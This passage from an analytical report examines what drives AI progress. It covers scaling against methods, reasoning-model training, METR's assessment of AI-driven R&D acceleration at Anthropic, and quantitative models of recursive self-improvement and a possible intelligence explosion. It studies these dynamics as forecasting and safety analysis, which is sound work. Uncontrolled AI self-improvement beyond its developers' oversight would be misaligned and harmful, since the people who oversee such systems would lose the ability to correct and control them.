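The ratio y / (1 − y) is the odds of a right answer, so ten times the computation multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. The computation behind the best models grew almost 5,000-fold in these data, enough to multiply the odds by about 19. Shared improvements in method were worth as much as 7.5 times the computation, which only doubles the odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to computation.

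Methods matter much more away from the frontier. Computation explains only about a third of the differences among all 809 models, and the amount that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The analysis also has a serious gap, because Mertens and colleagues calculated C from a model's parameters and training tokens. C therefore leaves out the computation a model uses for each answer and probably most of the computation used for reinforcement learning. Their data end only a few months after the first models trained to reason with reinforcement learning came out.

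Scale can't explain at least one of the gains since GPT-3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, guesses that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

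Better data probably accounts for much of the gains since GPT-3. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few new algorithms have had a massive effect and that people often credit algorithms with gains that came from data. Developers now filter web text heavily and add text that other models wrote for the tasks developers care about. When a larger model writes training text for a smaller one, part of the gain still comes from scale, but nobody counts the larger model's computation towards the smaller model.

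Some methods also become more valuable with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, they attribute most of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023 to the switch to transformers and a correction to how developers balanced parameters against data.

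The networks tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the result to the leading models is a very long extrapolation. But if the result is even roughly right for those models, the gains from scale and method can't be cleanly separated. The transformer dates from 2017, and it kept becoming more useful because developers kept building larger models with it.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

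GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of pretraining scale alone. It scored highest in the last part of Mertens and colleagues' data, and by their formula, computation accounts for 88% of its performance. But developers no longer cared most about exam scores. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

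GPT-5 followed in August. It did better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search, though it very likely used less training computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with illustrative figures. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on further training. With the new reinforcement learning methods, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model after $20 million of pretraining.

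Those methods had arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which the company probably built on GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times its pretraining computation to match o1 on difficult science and mathematics questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation. A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally, so each would be equivalent to roughly tripling the pretraining computation. These are rough estimates. The gains also varied by task, and reasoning models were hardly any better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

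Extra computation per answer does little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in single attempts and 13.4% by majority vote over 64 attempts, while o1 solved 79.2%. Longer reasoning can't explain all of the later progress, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 beat the earlier o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens.

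The new training also changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of ability, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. So the fairly sudden change in what leading models could do coincided with a new way of training them, not with their reaching a particular size.

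### One base model, trained in different ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek separated pretraining from later training more cleanly, because it built several models on one pretrained network with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares them:

| Test | Base model | V3: instruction training | R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | R1: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
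| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model attempt each question 16 times. A program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the required format, and nobody showed the model how to reason. The training then strengthened or weakened each attempt according to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

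where r is that attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16. If four attempts are right, for example, each of them gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 training steps, the model learned to write much longer solutions, check them and try another approach when one failed.

The models in all four columns share the same pretraining, so its scale can't explain the differences between them. The base model already had nearly all of the exam knowledge. Instruction training made it much better at doing what a user asked, and reinforcement learning made it much better at hard problems. V3's mathematics score exaggerates the effect of instruction training, because DeepSeek had also trained V3 on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

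A scaffold can improve a model's performance as much as training can, as Schema did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites many reports that small open models in good scaffolds are now nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025.

### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the best-known cases against relying on scale in June 2024, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing. They added that if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training text, more text will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks.

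They also thought developers might be running out of good text. By their estimate, transcribing all of YouTube would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta was already using for Llama 3. They warned that a trend can end without notice, as the rise in airliner speeds did in the 1970s when demand shifted toward fuel efficiency.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up well. They noticed that developers were moving towards smaller models with more training, and GPT-5 fits that pattern. They also thought self-generated practice would bring large gains in only a few fields, which fits the speed-up that Epoch AI measured, since it was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

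Their doubts about unfamiliar tasks have held up much less well. They pointed out that language models did poorly on tests of how efficiently they acquire new skills. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, and during 2026 the best models went from almost complete failure to high scores on it. Their main claim still stands, partly because it includes the word "alone". The models that made these gains also had reinforcement learning and better data, so the gains don't show what pretraining would have achieved by itself.

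The same history counts against the boldest supporters of scaling. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, recalls in Fortune (2025) that the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas wrote in 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In 2024, the biggest improvement in reasoning came from a change in training.

Transformer describes why several prominent researchers left large AI companies to build something else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that making language models larger won't be enough to reach human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict the consequences of actions and could let a system plan before it acts. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating people. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however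 densely developers weave it. Cao argues that a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored, so it can't produce truly new ideas on its own.

They are right that fixed weights are a problem, since today's models still lose most of what they learn in use. Cao's stronger claim is hard to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The case for world models is less settled. In one study, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map of the city contained many impossible routes. But the alternatives need scale too. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, calls the current ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and they will need far more data to improve as GPT-3 did.

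Even Gwern, one of the strongest advocates of scaling, thinks the standard account leaves something out. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) observes that people learn from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do, and that even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people while doing much worse than they do at most other things. This is a significant concession, because in 2020 Gwern expected human-level prediction to bring human-level understanding. Gwern now proposes training much larger networks in a very different way, but considers this proposal unlikely to be right.

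If a new approach is necessary, it may not be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. This estimate is very loose, but it is a fair reason to doubt that needing a new idea guarantees slow progress.

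### Does later training need a strong enough base?

A better reply from defenders of scaling is that the newer methods work only on a model that pretraining has already made good enough. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers scaled up because smaller models weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more problems after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more data also improved faster as that training continued.

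DeepSeek seemed to find a minimum model strength below which reinforcement learning fails, which would be roughly the kind of threshold the hypothesis proposes. In its early experiments, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer but more repetitive. It worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

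DeepSeek's formula suggests why a weak model would struggle. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a question teaches the model something is

1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16.

This is 15% when p is 1% and 81% when p is 10%. Training therefore becomes much more effective as the base model improves, but there is no exact threshold, and developers can help a weak model by giving it easier questions or more attempts. Such training can build on ability the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 problems that a small model solved only after a short period of reinforcement learning, and reports that the original model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each.

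Other results show that model size doesn't set the minimum needed for reinforcement learning to work. DeepSeek later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model increased the later benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did. According to *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), even models with under a billion parameters can benefit if their pretraining data suits the task.

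The training method also matters. In *DAPO* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME when trained with a plain version of DeepSeek's algorithm and 50% when trained with an improved version.

A small model can also skip much of this through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek got a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.6% on AIME this way, compared with 47.0% using reinforcement learning. But *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) notes that distillation limits how good the student model can become. To get past the best existing model, developers still need reinforcement learning or something like it, and a base model strong enough to benefit.

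### Learning without an answer key

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match to the threshold hypothesis, in tests of models that learned without an answer key. In one method, a model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct and trains on that. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.2% to 73.6% on a set of mathematics problems, almost exactly what it achieved with the real answers. A model with half a billion parameters fell from 23.4% to zero. The smaller model often produced no right answers to a question, so its most common answer was wrong and the training reinforced its mistakes.

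As in the earlier example of majority voting, the same procedure improves one model and ruins another. But Roy and colleagues made the procedure work for the small model by starting it on easy problems and ignoring any question on which no two of its answers agreed. It then reached 32.8%, close to the 33.8% it achieved with an answer key.

A model's starting score also doesn't reliably predict whether it can improve by learning from its own answers. One model with 1.5 billion parameters started at only 3.8% on the same problems, far below the smallest model's starting score, but learning from its own most common answers raised its score to 53.6%. Before this training, it could already solve 55% of a set of easier word problems, so it could probably do much of the mathematics and was scoring low for some simpler reason, such as how it presented its answers.

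A model does need some minimum ability before it can improve from its own answers, but that minimum depends on the task, the data and the training method, and it can be quite low. Models far smaller than the leading ones can improve at mathematics this way, though this has not enabled them to teach themselves everything else. People still chose the subject and supplied most of the problems.

### Which version of the hypothesis survives?

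The idea that pretraining alone will produce a system that teaches itself has lost most of its support. A much larger pretraining run might still produce one, but GPT-4.5 showed little sign of this. The improvements closest to self-directed learning, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, came in models that also had extensive further training, and these improvements were much larger when the models had better memory.

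The version about a model with a scaffold fits the evidence better, if it includes the later training. Scale makes the base model good enough for reinforcement learning and long reasoning to work. Those methods, together with lasting memory, could complete the learning loop. The threshold would have no fixed size, because better methods would lower it. Suppose reaching it with today's methods would take 1,000 times today's computation. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, today's computation would be enough in three years. At the low end of Ho's range, developers would still need 125 times as much after those three years.

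The version of the claim about the development process doesn't require scale to be the main cause of the gains. If better data and training methods brought much of the progress, AI systems that are good at finding such improvements could speed it up. But if the most valuable methods work well only in very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, those systems would also need more and more computation to use what they found.

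## How far does AI already speed up the making of better AI, and would the gains compound?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that improvements in AI would compound. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. billshope1 notes in *RSI for AI* that for most of the time since then, the idea suited science fiction better than business.

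Good's conclusion is less certain than he thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or that the machines may run short of something they need, such as computation for experiments. But AI can speed up progress before Good's machine exists by helping human researchers work faster, and they may then build AI that helps them more.

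### A laboratory with people in it

Researchers at an AI company improve its models in a loop. They think of a change to the training method, write the code, test it on small models and, if it works, use it in the next large one. AI can take over more and more of these steps, and each new model may do them better than the last. This process differs a good deal from one model teaching itself. What the company learns stays in its code and training methods rather than in any one model. Agents that rewrite their own code, such as AIDE², run a small version of this loop by themselves.

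AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, was an early example of AI speeding up AI development. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that the agent found better algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of that size.

People disagree about when to call such a loop "recursive self-improvement". In a note on the economists' paper, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI. Others require growth faster than exponential, or improvement with no people involved. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that would keep speeding up even if the company's human workforce and computation stopped growing. They reserve "intelligence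 explosion" for growth so fast that, in theory, capabilities would become infinite within a finite time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic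 did, however, give METR free use of its models for the analysis.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors speed up. Readers therefore can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its details about bottlenecks. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities.

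Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and clear answers. The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
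| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. A reader therefore could not rule out, from the published scores alone, that progress had hardly sped up.

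METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Models are nearing the maximum scores on the tests, so the tests may soon be of little use for measuring further progress.

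The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and that the old pace then resumed. The scores of later unreleased models don't fit that account. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI had linked to an earlier speed-up, don't fully explain the change either, because OpenAI introduced the first one in September 2024, well inside the period that METR used for comparison.

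I. J. Good's loop could explain the change, but so could several other things, and the total speed-up can't tell us which.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have brought it to roughly 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

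Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in response to METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

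METR's explanation must also account for the computation that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the computation that trains the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computation to match. Allowing for this extra computation brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. But the argument infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives. It would be much stronger with figures for how much computation researchers actually received, and only growth above the earlier trend would explain an acceleration.

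Employees' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that those programmers had little practice with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff.

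*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes two other Anthropic measures. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

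Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and that their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI helps only with the code, research output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The real figure could be lower. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people now use it to make things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate charts of a project's tasks. Some may enjoy programming with AI and do too much of it. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. The real figure could also be higher, because AI helps with more than code.

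In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that means 26% of working time, and AI did this part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Any speed-up beyond that would have to come from AI helping people with work they still led.

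METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". AI can still make a laboratory much faster as an assistant while someone else decides what to study. OpenAI has separate goals for this kind of assistance and for full automation. In October 2025 it announced that it was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

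### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computation or other inputs.

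Anthropic's public statements have moved steadily towards that threshold. In April 2026 it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report called research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In its stock-market listing documents, the company then said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

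The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

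METR (2026) had already raised a more basic problem in May, when it reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report and found that the employee survey was weak evidence. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

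Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. The argument relies on METR's finding of a doubling and its judgement that most of the doubling is now due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The published numbers are consistent with either answer. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and the part it attributes to AI is smaller. METR also compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. If progress was slow for part of that period, twice the average could be less than twice the fastest rate. But the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen, so if its research is still speeding up, Anthropic could meet the condition before measured progress reaches the threshold.

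The difference between 1.8 and 2.1 matters for safety, because the number is important under the company's own rules, but it has little bearing on whether the gains compound.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra also worked out that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, for three reasons.

Progress comes partly from using more computation to train models and partly from algorithms that use it better. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. If the contribution from computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply one and a half units a year to double the total, three times what they supplied before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would need to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because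 both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the computation for experiments has not grown faster than before. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to

labour^0.5 × experimental computation^0.5,

so tripling it through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Doubling it takes four times as much.

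These figures describe the start of the acceleration. Once research speeds up, a laboratory uses up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring does not speed up to compensate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Tenfold labour here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain in the same strict way. Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it. The essay calls even that gain very unlikely for the Mythos model. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

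The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt's formula uses 0.55 instead of 0.5:

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for algorithms to advance 2 times as fast | For 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 15.6 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

If Tadepalli is right about experiments, the estimates fall much further. When labour and experimental computation both triple, algorithmic progress also triples, so the speedup should not be squared. Cotra's four to nine times would then be only two to three, close to what Kwa inferred from the code. The staff polls agree with Cotra's tenfold figure, but they would be weak evidence for either answer.

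Cotra's more alarming conclusion is that extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubled pace alone is not enough to establish that the acceleration compounds. A factory that replaces hand tools with machines may work twice as fast from then on without getting any faster at improving its machines.

### When would progress keep accelerating?

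To see what compounding requires, suppose that AI does all of a company's research and that the company buys no more chips. If its software efficiency (the capability it gets from a given amount of computation) doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Now suppose that every time the company doubles the total research it has ever done, efficiency doubles r times. To double efficiency once more, it has to multiply that total by 2^(1/r). If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research as it has done so far, and if r is 2, only about 1.4 times as much. Since it also has twice as many researchers as it had for the previous doubling, each doubling takes

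2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress continues but gets slower and slower. (The R in the earlier model of a learning threshold was a different quantity, the number of new skills that each skill makes possible.)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

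| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |

With r at 1.5, the doublings take less than five years in total, however many there are. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, though in practice it would stop, if only because no program can be infinitely efficient. With r at 0.7, the first ten doublings take more than fifty years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also describes these two opposing effects, with self-improvement speeding up progress and diminishing returns slowing it down.

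Researchers estimate r by comparing how much work went into a field with how much its software improved. The evidence for AI is not very good. According to Whitfill and Wu, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that r could be above 1, but their results varied between kinds of software. Cunningham and colleagues cite that work and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson to conclude that existing algorithms do not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI doing the research.

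In most industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. AI research has been unusually productive so far. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, though the number of people working on them also grew enormously.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, while people still do much of the research. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. That is about 60% of the required gain, and the effect was getting stronger. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation,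 and the engineers' reports have the same weaknesses as other employees' impressions.

Their September result is compatible with METR's November result, because the pace of progress can double while a laboratory adopts AI even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating afterwards. The best test would be to hold staff and computing power constant and see whether progress still sped up, but leading companies are unlikely to try this.

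### Experiments need computation

The calculation of r assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research, but they have to test their ideas on the same chips as before. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling the labour while experimental computation stays fixed multiplies research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if r is above about 1.8, because 0.55 × r has to be above 1.

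The outcome could be better or worse than this, depending on how easily thought can replace experiments. Researchers who think harder may design smaller experiments or avoid useless ones. If they can always do this, a shortage of computation never stops them, and the original condition holds. If every new idea needs its own large test, research soon reaches a ceiling that even an unlimited number of AI researchers can't raise.

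Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether more research labour can make up for scarce computation, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If a company responds by using much more computation per employee, labour and computation are probably good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company uses σ% more of it per worker. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computation, but if σ is below 1, it can't do so for long.

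In the first version of the analysis, σ was 2.58, so an acceleration based on software alone looked possible. The second version counted experiments rather than computation, on the assumption that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. In this version, σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

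The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

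AI companies' computing power is also growing. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. Kwa puts the current growth at a factor of three per year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research by about 1.6 a year with no extra labour. Better models also bring in money for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. But more chips require more factories, electricity and investment, which can't double every few months indefinitely.

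### Low-hanging fruit

Some critics doubt that AI's current contributions to research will extend to the parts that matter most. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. Several prominent researchers have remarked that agents can contribute to advanced research by themselves, but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new model might bring a burst of improvements and then run out of ones it can find. Progress would fall back to the speed of human researchers until a more capable model arrived. Whether the gains compound then depends on whether the improvements one model finds are enough to build a model that can find noticeably harder ones.

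The large improvement in making training code run faster fits this picture. That task has a clear goal and an automatic check, whereas choosing which line of research to spend six months on has neither. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility, that AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag. This feedback loop could then run fast inside a laboratory but have much less effect outside it.

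*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI already helps people filter data, write code and set up experiments, and that this will make models better. Its main doubt is about the effects on the economy and society, which depend on people adopting the technology. It suggests that more capable models will probably remove fewer of the obstacles to adoption than enthusiasts expect.

An acceleration might stop because data, computation or experiments run short, or because AI is good only at particular kinds of research, but none of these reasons is yet well supported by measurements. In its note on the economists' paper, METR found the evidence for each less than overwhelming. When METR assessed Anthropic, it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That is probably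 the most important finding on whether the gains will compound, but it is also one of the hardest to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Acceleration without a jump

Suppose that r is 1.2 and that a company releases a new model each time its software doubles in efficiency. If the first model takes 12 months, the second takes 10.7 and the tenth about four. Each model improves on the last by the same factor, so comparing successive models would reveal no jump, and the acceleration would be visible only in the release dates.

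As in the earlier model of learning, raising r past 1 makes little difference at first. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 13 months when r is 0.9 and 11.3 months when r is 1.1.

METR's finding is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but very little evidence that a language model can now acquire new capabilities by itself, since none of these models has to learn anything on its own.

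Faster research could still bring that ability sooner. Today's models lack a reliable way to retain what they learn during use, and researchers are looking for one. If algorithmic progress really is two to three times as fast as before, work that would have taken six years might take two or three.

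## Could a further change be seen coming?

If AI research is speeding up, forecasters will have less time to notice that a system is close to learning by itself. They can look at how often other technologies have improved suddenly, trends in what models can already do, and small models for hints about larger ones. Nobody designed these methods to detect unaided learning, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

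### How often has technology jumped?

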